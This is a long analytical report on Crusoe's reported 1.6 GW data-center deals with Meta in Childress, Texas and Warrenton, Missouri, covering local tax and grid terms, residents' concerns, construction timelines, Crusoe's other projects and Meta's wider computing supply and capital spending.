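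The project appeals to the city because of the tax revenue. Steve Etcher of the Warren County Economic Development Council told the aldermen in January that it would bring an additional $77.8 million in property taxes, including $44 million for the school district. He also said that tax revenue in the community would rise by 110%, which implies existing revenue of about $71 million over the same period. The local school district alone takes in $58 million a year, though part of that is state money, so the $77.8 million is probably an annual figure and not a total for several decades. Etcher gave the estimate three months before the vote on the tax reduction, and it is unclear whether it accounts for a reduction.

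### Who supplies Warrenton's electricity, and who pays for the grid?

Ameren Missouri, the state's largest electric utility, is the likely supplier, but neither it nor Crusoe appears to have confirmed this publicly. The main evidence is indirect. Residents who looked into the project asked the city about Ameren's role, and Ameren has been signing up data centers across its territory. An electric cooperative also serves parts of Warren County, so the site's location alone doesn't prove that Ameren will supply it.

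If Ameren is the supplier, Crusoe would be subject to special terms for customers whose peak demand is 75 MW or more. Even one Warrenton building would use several times that. The Missouri Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Ameren Missouri Large Load Power Rate Plan with Customer Protections* describes these terms as a unanimous settlement. The parties included the Sierra Club, a group of industrial power users, and Google, which is building a data center nearby.

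The plan was developed in late 2025 under a new state law, Senate Bill 4 (unrelated to the Texas bill). According to S&P Global (2025), a large customer has to pay all of its direct interconnection costs before it connects, and it gets no discount on its rates. It also has to provide collateral worth two years of minimum monthly bills, which it owes even if it uses little or no power. The collateral protects Ameren's other customers for a while if a data center closes or never opens.

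"Direct" covers the lines and equipment that connect a particular site, but it does not clearly cover new power plants or stronger transmission lines that serve the whole region. Ameren recovers the cost of those plants and lines through the rates all its customers pay, including data centers. Other customers benefit if the data centers pay more in rates than they add in costs, but they lose money if Ameren builds plants for demand that doesn't last. The collateral covers only two years, while a power plant takes decades to pay off.

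When the regulator approved the new terms, Ameren said it had revised its generation plan in February 2025 to serve up to 2 GW of new demand (Ameren Missouri, 2025). By that fall it had signed construction agreements with data-center customers for about 3 GW. Some of those customers may never build, but if most of them do, Ameren will need more plants than it planned in February, and the terms for sharing their cost will matter a great deal.

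Ameren Missouri (2026) argues that large customers lower everyone else's bills by helping to pay for fixed costs such as existing lines and plants, and cites a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates. The argument is sound within limits, but the study's conclusion depends on having protections in place, and new demand can raise other customers' bills when it requires expensive new plants.

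In August, Ameren Missouri (2026) projected that committed data-center customers would save its customers $21 million in base rates over two years. Ameren has about 1.2 million electric customers in Missouri, so the average saving would be less than $9 a year, too little for most households to notice. The projection is also a poor guide to rates in the 2030s, when the cost of new plants will have reached bills.

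### What residents objected to

The dispute at Warrenton began before anyone had publicly named Crusoe. In the summer of 2025, Änna Farrar, who ran a home daycare in Warren County, was researching possible power lines near the family's home. Farrar found plans for a data center two miles from Farrar's parents' home, according to KXCV's *Residents fill information gaps as data centers come knocking* (2026), a report by the Columbia Missourian.

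That August, Farrar asked the aldermen who the developer was, which parcels were under contract, how the site would be cooled, and whether the project or ordinary ratepayers would fund the substation upgrades. The city had few answers. Brandy Walters, the city administrator, said that no developer had submitted a site plan and that the matter appeared to be outside the city's jurisdiction, according to Citizen Portal's *Residents press board for information on proposed data center* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a recording of the meeting.

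The data center discussed at the August meeting is almost certainly Crusoe's, though nobody named a developer at the time and several other projects were under discussion nearby. Amazon and Google are both building in Montgomery County, the next county to the west, and the town of Foristell was considering sites of its own. But KXCV describes the data center from the meeting as the one that later received the city's approval and the 75% tax reduction, and that is Crusoe's. The city documents Farrar found also described two buildings of 800,000 square feet, which matches Crusoe's plan.

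The officials may well have been telling the truth in August, when no application had reached them. Farrar worried that the important decisions would be made in private before one did. Five months later the aldermen approved the project unanimously at a public meeting, without any public statement of who would use the site. Meta was not named until June. Residents did get a hearing, but Crusoe had probably chosen the land and begun work on the power supply well before it.

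Some of the stronger accusations in the area concern other projects and are not evidence about how Warrenton dealt with Crusoe. Officials in Montgomery County told a resident that they had signed nondisclosure agreements, and opponents sued to stop an Amazon data center in the same county.

Water was the other early concern. Angie Krekler, who relies on a private well, told the aldermen in August that large industrial users could draw down the groundwater. Opponents brought up the water supply again in January. A closed-loop system like the one Crusoe has promised at Childress would remove most of the risk, because it needs little water once it is full. Residents would have more reason for confidence if the city had required one in the permit, but the reported conditions cover only noise, lighting and trees.

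At the January meeting, people also spoke about noise, light, health and the loss of a quiet rural setting. Chris Sutton said that people who had bought homes there for the privacy and wildlife would no longer have either. The city's conditions at least partly address the noise and light, but not Sutton's main point, because trees and shorter poles will not make two buildings of this size feel rural.

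Farrar ran for alderman in April and lost, and now works part-time for a campaign for more openness and greater local benefits from data centers in Missouri. Farrar hasn't called for a ban on AI.

### Construction status and opening dates

Official and company sources give one picture of the schedule, and the trackers give a somewhat different one.

| | Official records and company statements | Trackers' estimates |
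|---|---|---|
| Childress, status | Crusoe expected to start in the third quarter of 2026; three buildings registered with the state in September | Under construction since July 2026 |
| Childress, opening | No date announced | First building complete in February 2028 |
| Warrenton, status | Site plan approved in January 2026; tax terms approved in April | Planned |
| Warrenton, opening | Equipment installation from spring 2027 | Second building in 2029 |

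Crusoe forecast that work at Childress would begin in the third quarter, the trackers show that it did, and the state registrations in September fit that timing. The February 2028 target is for completing one building. Crusoe could switch on part of it earlier, and Baxtel's page also lists 2027 as the planned year for the site, with expansion through 2028.

The trackers Cleanview and Baxtel both expect the second building at Warrenton in 2029, two years after Crusoe's date for the first equipment. These dates are consistent if Crusoe finishes the first building well before the second. The two trackers may have taken 2029 from the same source, so their agreement adds little support for that date.

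If the spring 2027 date holds, Warrenton could receive its first computers before the first Childress building is complete, even though the trackers show Childress further along. At Abilene, Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 and had power in the first two buildings within a year. To match that pace at Warrenton, it would have needed to start by about spring 2026. Data Center Map lists further reviews and permits that Crusoe needed before construction, and no public record shows when, or whether, it obtained them. Crusoe said in June that its campuses beyond Abilene were all in some stage of site work or construction, which would include Warrenton, its only Missouri campus. But site work begins long before a building is ready for servers, so equipment installation seems more likely to start in late 2027 or 2028 than in spring 2027.

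## Who is Crusoe, and who else buys from it?

Whether Meta gets its capacity on time depends largely on Crusoe, which was founded in 2018 and switched on its first very large data center only in 2025. Crusoe built the first part of that campus, in Abilene, quickly but later had trouble keeping it online. It also lost a Wyoming project similar in size to Abilene before the customer had signed.

### From waste gas to data centers

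Oil wells often produce natural gas in places with no pipeline, and producers commonly burn it on site. Crusoe began by using this gas to generate electricity for bitcoin mining, as Torrence, Lim and colleagues reported for Bloomberg in *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* (2026). Mining suits remote oil fields because electricity is its main running cost and the computers need only a modest internet connection. An AI campus needs much more from a site, but finding enough power is again the hardest part.

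Crusoe sold the mining business in 2025 to NYDIG, a bitcoin financial company, although Sacra dates the announcement to late 2024. It now has two businesses, developing data centers for other companies and running Crusoe Cloud. It makes some of the electrical equipment for both in Colorado, Oklahoma and Louisiana, and ships it ready to install. Buyers often wait a long time for such equipment, so making it in-house can shorten a project.

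Annual recurring revenue from Crusoe's cloud business grew 150% during 2025, according to a Crusoe blog post cited by Sacra, but without a starting figure, the size of the business is unclear. Crusoe is also building small, factory-made data centers called Spark, which trucks can carry to wherever power is available. They are mainly for inference, or running a trained AI model to answer users. Some already operate in Reno, Nevada, on solar panels and used car batteries, according to TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026). Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, said the factory near Denver could eventually make up to 1 GW of Spark capacity a year.

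### Oracle, OpenAI and Microsoft at Abilene

Oracle leases the 1.2 GW Abilene campus for OpenAI's use. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, the AI infrastructure project that President Trump helped promote in 2025.

Crusoe raised the money in two steps. In October 2024 it formed a $3.4 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure for the first two buildings, which total 206 MW, according to Built In's *Crusoe Enters $3.4B Joint Venture to Build AI Data Center in Texas* (2024). By May 2025 the partners had expanded the venture to $15 billion to cover all eight buildings. Outside investors share the cost and ownership of the buildings, and Oracle's rent ultimately repays them and any lenders. A developer can raise far more this way than on its own credit, but only after a financially strong tenant has signed.

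In June 2026 Crusoe listed the first two buildings as operational and the other six as under construction, so about 206 MW was running, a sixth of the campus's capacity. At least one of the six was behind its original schedule. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation record for Building 3 gave an estimated completion date of March 21, 2026. Crusoe may have finished some of the six since June.

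The two working buildings have not run smoothly. Torrence and colleagues, citing unnamed people, reported that buildings went offline for days early in 2026 after winter weather affected the liquid cooling. Crusoe also had trouble running gas generators at the site, and another company, VoltaGrid, was brought in to help supply power. Oracle told Bloomberg that Crusoe "remains a strong and reliable partner." That statement is weak evidence against such a specific account, because Crusoe is still building six data centers for Oracle, which gives Oracle good reason to praise it.

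Oracle and OpenAI had been expected to expand at Abilene, but they decided against it and later signed with other developers. The outages may have contributed to that decision, though no one has said so on the record.

Microsoft took the expansion instead, and Crusoe announced the 900 MW campus on March 27, 2026. Microsoft is to rent 700 MW, close to the IT load planned for its two buildings, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026). As of June, Crusoe had only recently broken ground, and Sacra gives mid-2027 as the target for the first building.

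### Google's campus near Amarillo

Google's Goodnight campus is on former ranch land near the town of Claude, about 30 miles southeast of Amarillo. Crusoe originally planned a $29 billion, 1,030 MW project with seven buildings, according to New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*. The current plan has six buildings.

In November 2025 Google announced a $40 billion investment in Texas, including one data center in Armstrong County, where the town of Claude is, and two in Haskell County, The Texas Tribune reported. New Project Media reported soon afterwards that Crusoe had agreed to sell Goodnight to Google.

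The arrangement at Goodnight is quite different from the one at Abilene. Trinetti writes that Google took control of the main site through a synthetic lease led by Bank of America. In a synthetic lease, a company set up for the financing holds legal title to a property and rents it to the user, who typically bears most of the risk of ownership and can buy the property when the lease ends. If Goodnight works this way, Google is effectively the owner, and Crusoe earns money by developing the campus rather than by collecting rent for years.

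The power supply is less settled than the ownership. Cleanview's *Crusoe Goodnight Campus* describes a plan for the first four buildings to use the grid and the last two to run entirely on on-site gas turbines. But Google told Cleanview that it had not agreed to buy power from the proposed gas plant, and Trinetti reported in late September that the plant's permits and water supply were still unresolved. If the plant is delayed, the last two buildings could be finished but have no electricity.

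Satellite images from February 2026 showed two buildings up, four under construction and no turbines. Google was still building the campus in September, and Cleanview expects the first phase to be complete in 2027.

### The 4.9 GW total and the 40 GW pipeline

In its June announcement, Crusoe also claimed a development pipeline of more than 40 GW, including the 4.9 GW under contract. The remaining 35 GW or so had no signed customer. It included sites where Crusoe was still negotiating with a tenant and sites in "advanced development," a phrase with no standard meaning.

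Crusoe compared its 40 GW pipeline with a McKinsey projection that the world will need 156 GW of AI-related data-center capacity by 2030. The pipeline would be about a quarter of that, far more than one developer is likely to build by then.

Many other developers have announced large sites without customers. Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy-data company Enverus, said most projects from companies like Crusoe haven't publicly disclosed a tenant because they don't have one. Kearl predicted that as many as 80% to 85% of US projects would be canceled, mainly for lack of chips and other supplies (Jean, 2026, *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center*). Even if that is too pessimistic, the 4.9 GW is a much better guide to what Crusoe will build than the 40 GW.

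Very little of the 4.9 GW was running in June. The two working buildings at Abilene account for about 4% of it, and Crusoe has not published how much capacity its cloud adds.

| Site | Customer | Capacity | Arrangement | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first campus | Oracle, for OpenAI's use | 1.2 GW | Long lease | Two of eight buildings running in June 2026 |
| Abilene, second campus | Microsoft | 0.9 GW | Lease | Under construction |
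| Goodnight, near Amarillo | Google | About 1 GW | Google controls the site and Crusoe develops it | Under construction |
| Childress and Warrenton | Meta, according to unnamed sources | About 1.6 GW | Undisclosed, probably leases | Childress under construction, Warrenton at an earlier stage |
| Crusoe Cloud | Many cloud customers | Undisclosed | Crusoe rents out working machines | Partly running |

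### Is Meta's 1.6 GW part of the total?

The 4.9 GW probably includes Meta's capacity, so adding the two figures would risk counting it twice. *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (Bass, 2026) identified one of the two unnamed Texas campuses on Crusoe's June list as the site at Claude, which supports matching the other to Childress.

The capacities also fit, since the four customers have 4.73 GW between them with Goodnight at its original 1,030 MW. If Goodnight's current figure of about 1 GW is IT load, its total power would be 1.2 to 1.34 GW. The four customers would then need 4.9 to 5.04 GW, leaving nothing for the cloud, though rounding could explain that.

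Meta's 1.6 GW may instead have come on top of the 4.9 GW. The total would then be 6.5 GW, which is also consistent with Crusoe's later growth, as Lochmiller was claiming more than 6 GW under contract by September.

This alternative is very unlikely for Warrenton. Crusoe said in June that it already had a contracted campus in Missouri where some work was under way, and its only other known project in the state did not become public until July. The alternative is harder to rule out for Childress. If Jayton was the second Texas campus on the June list, Childress could have been a later addition of about 1 GW. But Childress was further along, since construction began there in July and Crusoe did not register the Jayton buildings until the fall. Before Meta was named, Crusoe had also reportedly said that both of Meta's sites had tenants.

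In September, TechSpot listed two Crusoe projects in Texas besides Abilene and Google's campus, one more than in June. The addition is probably Jayton. If Jayton's two buildings each have a third of a gigawatt, as at Childress, they would bring the total to only about 5.6 GW, so Crusoe must also have signed other contracts or planned more power for Jayton.

### How Crusoe lost the Wyoming project

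In July 2025 Crusoe and Tallgrass, an energy company backed by the investment firm Blackstone, announced Project Jade, a 1.8 GW campus south of Cheyenne, Wyoming, that could grow to 10 GW. Crusoe would build the data center, and Tallgrass would build a power plant next to it, fueled mostly by natural gas.

Crusoe had no signed customer. According to Torrence and colleagues, it had approached Oracle, which doubted the power plan and was reluctant to work with Crusoe beyond Abilene. In August 2025, while raising money at a $10 billion valuation, Crusoe told investors that Google was considering a deal in Wyoming similar to the one at Goodnight. The parties also discussed having a neocloud lease the capacity with Google's backing, which would have kept some of the cost off Google's balance sheet.

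On June 9, 2026, the day it announced its 4.9 GW total, Crusoe said it had paused work in Wyoming "at the request of our customer." Its partners contradicted this within a day. Black Hills, the local utility, said that the project had not paused and that the utility was working directly with the customer. The customer had already paid more than $200 million in refundable contributions to secure generating equipment. Tallgrass officials told Jean that Crusoe had left roughly two months earlier and that work had never stopped.

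Torrence and colleagues gave a third account on June 11, citing sources who said Crusoe was being pressured to leave because Google had raised concerns about its costs and timetable. A Crusoe spokesperson replied that the company had been in exclusive talks with a potential customer but had no signed agreement, and that it had stopped work at the site. A person familiar with Crusoe's business said its budget was within the customer's range and the company was still negotiating to stay involved.

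These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Crusoe had stopped its own work while the power companies continued theirs. But Crusoe's statement was misleading. It suggested that the customer wanted to delay the project, and it called Google a customer when Google hadn't signed. Black Hills and Tallgrass had an incentive to sound confident because both stood to lose if the project looked doubtful, but later events supported them.

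Crusoe's reason for leaving is harder to establish. The claim about costs and delays comes only from unnamed people, and Google declined to comment. Kearl wrote in *Jade Without the Builder* that Crusoe now faced questions about its ability to carry out projects. That seems fair, especially after the trouble at Abilene, but it is a judgment about Crusoe's reputation and doesn't show what went wrong in Wyoming.

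In July Google was revealed as the customer. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *Google Revealed As Customer Behind 2.7GW Data Center Campus Near Cheyenne, Wyoming* that its subsidiary Jupiter Star Holdings took over the development, which was renamed Project Tembo. The 2.7 GW in that headline appears to describe the power supply, not a larger data center. Авдеев (2026) explains in *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД* that the figure includes reserve capacity. Under contracts signed in September, Black Hills will provide up to 590 MW through the grid and manage about 2.1 GW of other companies' generation on a private network. Power is due to start flowing in late 2027, and the campus is due to reach full load in 2030.

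On November 5, Google put its Wyoming investment at $17 billion in *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026). The next day, Crusoe announced that Google had acquired its Wyoming site for an undisclosed price. Crusoe had chosen the site, obtained government approvals and planned the power, and Google presumably paid for that work. Crusoe presented the sale as the completion of its work, but it had also set out to build the data center, and it lost that much larger job.

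Google is in charge, but the lease for some of the land is still undecided. In early December, Wyoming delayed its decision on whether to give Google and Tallgrass exclusive use of 1,700 acres of state land, potentially for 70 years, according to *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease* (Bleizeffer, 2026).

Crusoe was easy to replace in Wyoming because Google had signed nothing with it and was already dealing directly with the companies supplying the power. Crusoe could sell the land and permits, but they did not secure its place in the project. At Abilene, where Oracle had signed leases for eight buildings, it kept them all despite the outages and turned down only the expansion it had not signed for.

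Two cases are too few for a firm rule, but they suggest that a signed contract secures a project much better than exclusive talks or an announcement. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Meta has signed for Childress and Warrenton, so Crusoe is less likely to lose those projects the way it lost the one in Wyoming. The buildings could still be late. Wyoming also gives some reason to trust Crusoe's 4.9 GW figure, because Crusoe left the project out of that total while it had no signed customer there.

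### New money and a few large customers

Crusoe still attracted investors after losing the Wyoming project. In September 2026 it raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of about $30.9 billion, roughly three times its 2025 valuation. TechSpot, citing a Wall Street Journal interview with Lochmiller, named Atreides Management, Valor Equity Partners and Mubadala Investment as the lead investors. Other investors included Founders Fund, TPG and the Qatar Investment Authority. Since the valuation includes the new money, the investors received about an eighth of the company.

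The $3.9 billion is small compared with Crusoe's commitments. It would pay for about 0.3 GW of buildings and power at the estimated cost of the two Abilene campuses, $12.5 billion to $14.2 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe therefore still needs partners and lenders for each large campus, as it did at Abilene. In October, it also announced a $700 million financing facility from Neuberger Specialty Finance for power infrastructure.

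Some of Crusoe's energy plans are much less firm. The Energy Mag reported that Crusoe and the reactor company Aalo Atomics had agreed to put 50 MW nuclear plants at Crusoe data centers by the end of 2029. The companies disclosed no purchase commitments or commercial sites, and Aalo's test reactor had sustained a chain reaction but not yet generated commercial electricity.

Crusoe depends on a handful of customers. If Meta's capacity is part of the 4.9 GW, the approximate shares are:

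| Customer | Share of the 4.9 GW |
|---|---|
| Meta | 33% |
| Oracle | 24% |
| Google | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Crusoe Cloud | 3% |

Meta would be Crusoe's largest customer, although its share is only about a quarter of the more than 6 GW that Crusoe now reports. Oracle's share also depends on OpenAI, which uses the computing at Abilene.

These shares measure capacity, not revenue. Crusoe Cloud should bring in much more per megawatt than a lease, because its prices include the chips. Google's share may bring in less over time if Crusoe is only developing the campus. Still, losing one large customer would hurt Crusoe badly, unless it could find a replacement as quickly as it did when Microsoft took the Abilene expansion.

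### Jayton and Callaway County

Little evidence supports the suggestion that Meta might lease Crusoe's $4.8 billion Jayton campus. It appeared in the headline of Udinmwen's report, but the report's summary said that almost nobody knew who would move in. Neither company has linked Meta to the site.

Meta is a plausible tenant for Jayton, since it is already Crusoe's reported customer at Childress and is leasing capacity from many developers. But Microsoft, Google and Oracle are plausible tenants too, and Crusoe could also use some of the space for its own cloud. Any capacity Meta leased at Jayton would be in addition to the 1.6 GW.

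Crusoe's second Missouri project is in Callaway County, west of Warrenton. The company and the local chamber of commerce held an open house about it in Kingdom City on July 14, 2026 (Kaminski, 2026, *AI infrastructure company unveils plans for Callaway County data center*). On November 30, a group called Protect Callaway County held a forum where residents could question the county commissioners about their agreements with Crusoe (Berlin, 2026, *'The wild, wild west'*). No customer for the project is publicly known, and nothing connects it to Meta.

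## Where do the deals fit in Meta's supply of computing?

Meta gets its computing from campuses it develops and from outside companies. In October 2025, Meta (2025) told investors that its computing needs had grown more than it expected a quarter earlier, and that it would meet them by building and by "contracting with third party cloud providers." The Crusoe deals add about 1.6 GW to the outside supply. That is roughly a third of the capacity Meta plans for Hyperion, its largest campus, and more than it plans for either El Paso or Alberta.

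### Meta's own campuses

Hyperion is in Richland Parish, a rural part of Louisiana with about 20,000 people. The site covers nearly 4,000 acres, according to The Next Web, about 15 times the area of Crusoe's campus at Childress.

Hyperion's budget was about $10 billion when Meta broke ground in December 2024 and $27 billion by October 2025, according to *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center Into A $50 Billion Megaproject* (Sweezy, 2026). In July 2026 Meta raised it to more than $50 billion, for more than 5 GW of capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already said that Hyperion would eventually reach 5 GW, so the July announcement mostly added money to an existing plan.

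The $50 billion for Hyperion doesn't include chips. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that put the total at $250 billion with processors and related items, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 1.6 GW would cost $80 billion to build and equip, well above the estimate of $45 billion to $61 billion based on Epoch AI's figures for Abilene.

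Entergy, the local utility, plans ten new power plants for the campus, along with 1.5 GW of solar power and storage and more than 100 miles of transmission lines. Fortune put the gas plants at 7.5 GW, 50% more than Hyperion's stated capacity of 5 GW. Some of the excess is presumably reserve, and some may be because Meta's figure counts only the power used by computing equipment rather than the campus's total power.

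Hyperion will take years to complete. In 2025 Meta expected to have 2 GW running there by 2030, though the later expansion may have changed that schedule.

Meta is building a 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas. When it broke ground in October 2025, it planned to open the site in 2028. In July 2026 it announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock to develop the campus, as Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). Nutall reported in *Meta Announces Large Solar Purchase Agreement in Texas* (2026) that a gas plant planned for El Paso is more than twice the size of Meta's new solar project. The campus's published cost is $10 billion, about the same per gigawatt as Hyperion's budget without chips, so it probably excludes chips too.

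Meta also began work in July 2026 on a 1 GW site in Alberta, its first data center in Canada and its 33rd overall. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that Prometheus, Meta's 1 GW cluster in New Albany, Ohio, would come online in 2026. In February 2026 Meta broke ground on another 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana.

| Campus | Planned capacity | Published cost | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana | More than 5 GW | More than $50 billion, without chips | Under construction since December 2024; 2 GW by 2030 under the 2025 plan |
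| El Paso, Texas | 1 GW | $10 billion | Under construction; opening planned for 2028 |
| Alberta, Canada | 1 GW | No figure here | Construction began in July 2026 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 1 GW | No figure here | First operation planned for 2026 |
| Lebanon, Indiana | 1 GW | More than $10 billion | Construction began in February 2026 |

### Contracts with outside suppliers

CoreWeave has the largest publicly priced contracts with Meta. The two companies have had a master agreement since December 2023, and Meta reserves capacity under it through separate orders. Its September 2025 order was worth up to $14.2 billion. Meta signed another in March 2026 for about $21 billion, bringing its total commitment to roughly $35.2 billion, according to StorageNewsletter. Part of the $21 billion pays for an expansion option that Meta held under the earlier order.

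CoreWeave (2026) announced the new order on April 9, saying it would provide capacity for inference across several locations, including some of the first systems built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave, Meta Strike Latest $21 Billion Deal for AI Computing* (2026) put the combined value of the contracts at $35 billion, which agrees with the StorageNewsletter total. Meta's payments depend on CoreWeave delivering the service.

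Meta's first agreement with Nebius, a Dutch neocloud, was worth $3 billion, according to Particle News. In March 2026 Meta agreed to spend up to $27 billion more over five years, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026). Of that, $12 billion is for capacity reserved for Meta, with delivery starting in early 2027.

The other $15 billion works more like a guarantee. Nebius intends to sell that capacity to other customers first, and Meta has agreed to buy what remains, according to Capacity's *Nebius inks $27bn AI cloud infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026). If Nebius finds enough customers, Meta may pay much less than $27 billion. Bloomberg and Capacity both describe a commitment, although Particle News says Meta "can" buy the extra capacity, which sounds like an option.

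Meta also rents computing from Google, one of its main competitors in advertising and AI. Press reports in August 2025 described a six-year cloud agreement worth more than $10 billion. Reports in April 2026 described another multi-year deal, worth billions of dollars, for tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's AI accelerators. *AI算力需求持续火爆！Meta据称接近达成两笔大单 价值均达数百亿美元* (2026), a Chinese article by 财联社 about newer negotiations, also mentions the TPU deal.

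Those negotiations became public on December 2, 2026. Meta was close to renting about 375 MW of TPUs from Crux AI, a venture backed by Google's parent Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone, and was discussing a separate agreement with Google Cloud. Each deal could be worth tens of billions of dollars, but neither was final.

Crux AI plans to rent out 500 MW of TPUs in 2027, and Meta's 375 MW would take three-quarters of that. The length of the contract is less certain. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*, gives five years for the Crux AI lease, but 财联社 mentions a five-year TPU lease when discussing Google Cloud.

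Oracle also supplies Meta. In December 2025 it said new commitments from Meta and other customers had helped increase its backlog by $68 billion in a quarter, but it didn't give Meta's share.

The table lists the main public contracts and negotiations, including the Crusoe deals for comparison.

| Date | Supplier | Value or capacity | Length | What Meta gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google Cloud | More than $10 billion, reported | Six years | Cloud computing |
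| September 2025 | CoreWeave | Up to $14.2 billion | To December 2031 | Cloud access to Nvidia systems |
| November 2025 | Nebius | $3 billion | Five years | AI cloud capacity |
| December 2025 | Oracle | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Cloud computing |
| March 2026 | Nebius | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion | Five years | Reserved cloud capacity, plus capacity other customers don't buy |
| March 2026 | CoreWeave | About $21 billion | To December 2032 | Cloud capacity for inference |
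| Reported April 2026 | Google Cloud | Billions of dollars | Multi-year | TPUs |
| Reported June 2026 | Crusoe | About 1.6 GW | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; probably powered buildings |
| In talks, December 2026 | Crux AI | About 375 MW, tens of billions of dollars | Five years, reported | TPUs |
| In talks, December 2026 | Google Cloud | Tens of billions of dollars | Possibly five years | TPUs |

The CoreWeave and Nebius contracts total about $65 billion, including the full Nebius guarantee. 金融界 reported that Meta had about seven times as much, $454.5 billion, in binding non-lease contracts at the end of September. Not all of that is for computing, but Meta probably has other substantial cloud commitments whose prices are not public.

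### How the Crusoe deals differ

Most of the cloud contracts have a public price but no public figure for power, the reverse of the Crusoe deals. This may be partly because CoreWeave and Nebius are listed companies whose investors want to know how much revenue a contract will bring in, while the Crusoe figure was leaked.

The reports on the Crux AI talks are unusual because they give both a dollar value and a power capacity. "Tens of billions" implies at least $20 billion for 375 MW, or at least $53 billion per gigawatt, including use of the chips. If Crusoe charged Meta the same rate for finished machines, 1.6 GW would cost at least $85 billion, more than the CoreWeave and Nebius contracts combined.

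Meta's total commitments are large enough to make a cloud contract of this size possible, but Crusoe or its financiers would have to buy an enormous number of accelerators. That makes it somewhat more likely that Crusoe is mainly providing buildings and power. The Warrenton tax agreement is evidence against this, because it has Crusoe installing the servers.

At the same rate of $53 billion per gigawatt, the $65 billion that Meta has promised CoreWeave and Nebius would buy about 1.2 GW. The true figure is probably lower, since $53 billion is a minimum and some of the cloud contracts run longer than five years. Crusoe may therefore be supplying more power than CoreWeave and Nebius together, even if Meta pays it much less.

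The calculation applies a price for Google's TPUs to contracts for Nvidia's chips, and neither supplier's price per gigawatt is public. So it is useful for comparing the approximate size of the deals, but not for estimating what Meta will pay Crusoe.

Nebius is due to begin delivering its reserved capacity in early 2027, while most of the Crusoe capacity is not expected until 2028 or 2029.

Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said in July that the company's current plans aimed to maximize computing capacity in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and later, Meta wants to secure land, power, buildings and network connections now and decide on servers when it knows its needs better.

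Most of the capacity at Childress and Warrenton fits the later part of that plan. A lease on powered buildings would let Meta postpone choosing the chips, while a conventional cloud contract would require Meta to decide more of that in advance. Li was describing Meta's general strategy, not the Crusoe contracts, but the strategy is another reason to think a building lease is more likely.

### How large is 1.6 GW beside Meta's other capacity?

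Meta's reported 1.6 GW from Crusoe will equal 32% of Hyperion's capacity if Hyperion has 5 GW when complete. This assumes that both figures measure the same thing. If Hyperion's 5 GW is IT load and the Crusoe figure is total power, the Crusoe sites would have 1.19 to 1.33 GW of IT load, or 24% to 27% of Hyperion's.

The Crusoe agreements are more than the "incremental top-up" to Meta's construction program that The Next Web called them. The two sites would have a combined capacity of 1.6 GW, compared with 1 GW at the El Paso campus, and Meta could have all of it while much of Hyperion is still under construction. Under Meta's 2025 schedule, Hyperion would have only 2 GW by 2030. If the Crusoe sites open on the trackers' dates, they would be supplying almost as much by then.

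The five large campuses that Meta is developing total about 9 GW, counting Hyperion at 5 GW. Crusoe's 1.6 GW equals about 18% of that and would make up about 15% of the combined 10.6 GW.

Crusoe's share of Meta's entire supply must be below 15%, assuming Meta completes the five campuses as planned, because the 9 GW leaves out Meta's older data centers and all its other rented capacity. Meta's quarterly results include its spending on infrastructure but not its total computing capacity in gigawatts.

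Zuckerberg said in January 2026 that Meta planned to build tens of gigawatts this decade. If that means at least 20 GW, the 1.6 GW from the Crusoe deals would be at most 8% of the total. But the total is an ambition, so the named campuses are a better comparison for now.

### Capital expenditure in 2026 and 2027

Meta expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings (capital expenditure). It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). On average, analysts forecast about $140 billion for the year, almost double what Meta spent in 2025.

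Meta has raised the bottom of its forecast twice since spring, from $125 billion to $130 billion in July and to $135 billion in October. A low total is therefore less likely, but the top of the forecast has stayed at $145 billion.

Not all the growth in Meta's spending buys more computing. With its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) attributed its spending forecast to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data-center costs for future years. Higher prices mean Meta pays more for the same machines, and money spent on a building for 2028 adds no computing capacity in 2026.

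Meta has given no spending figure for 2027. In October it said only that it expected to keep investing heavily in its core business and newer AI projects, according to 第一财经's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026). Li had said in July that infrastructure plans were changing too quickly for a specific forecast. When an analyst on the July call mentioned public comments about doubling capacity in 2027, Li did not confirm a target. Spending also wouldn't rise in direct proportion to capacity, because Meta will have paid for some of the buildings and equipment earlier.

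Capital expenditure doesn't include everything Meta spends on computing. Cloud fees are generally operating expenses, and Meta listed outside cloud services among the reasons its costs had risen. If Meta leases buildings from Crusoe and buys its own chips, the chips would count as capital expenditure, but how the rent is counted would depend on the lease. The $135 billion to $145 billion can't be divided into owned and rented capacity without more detail.

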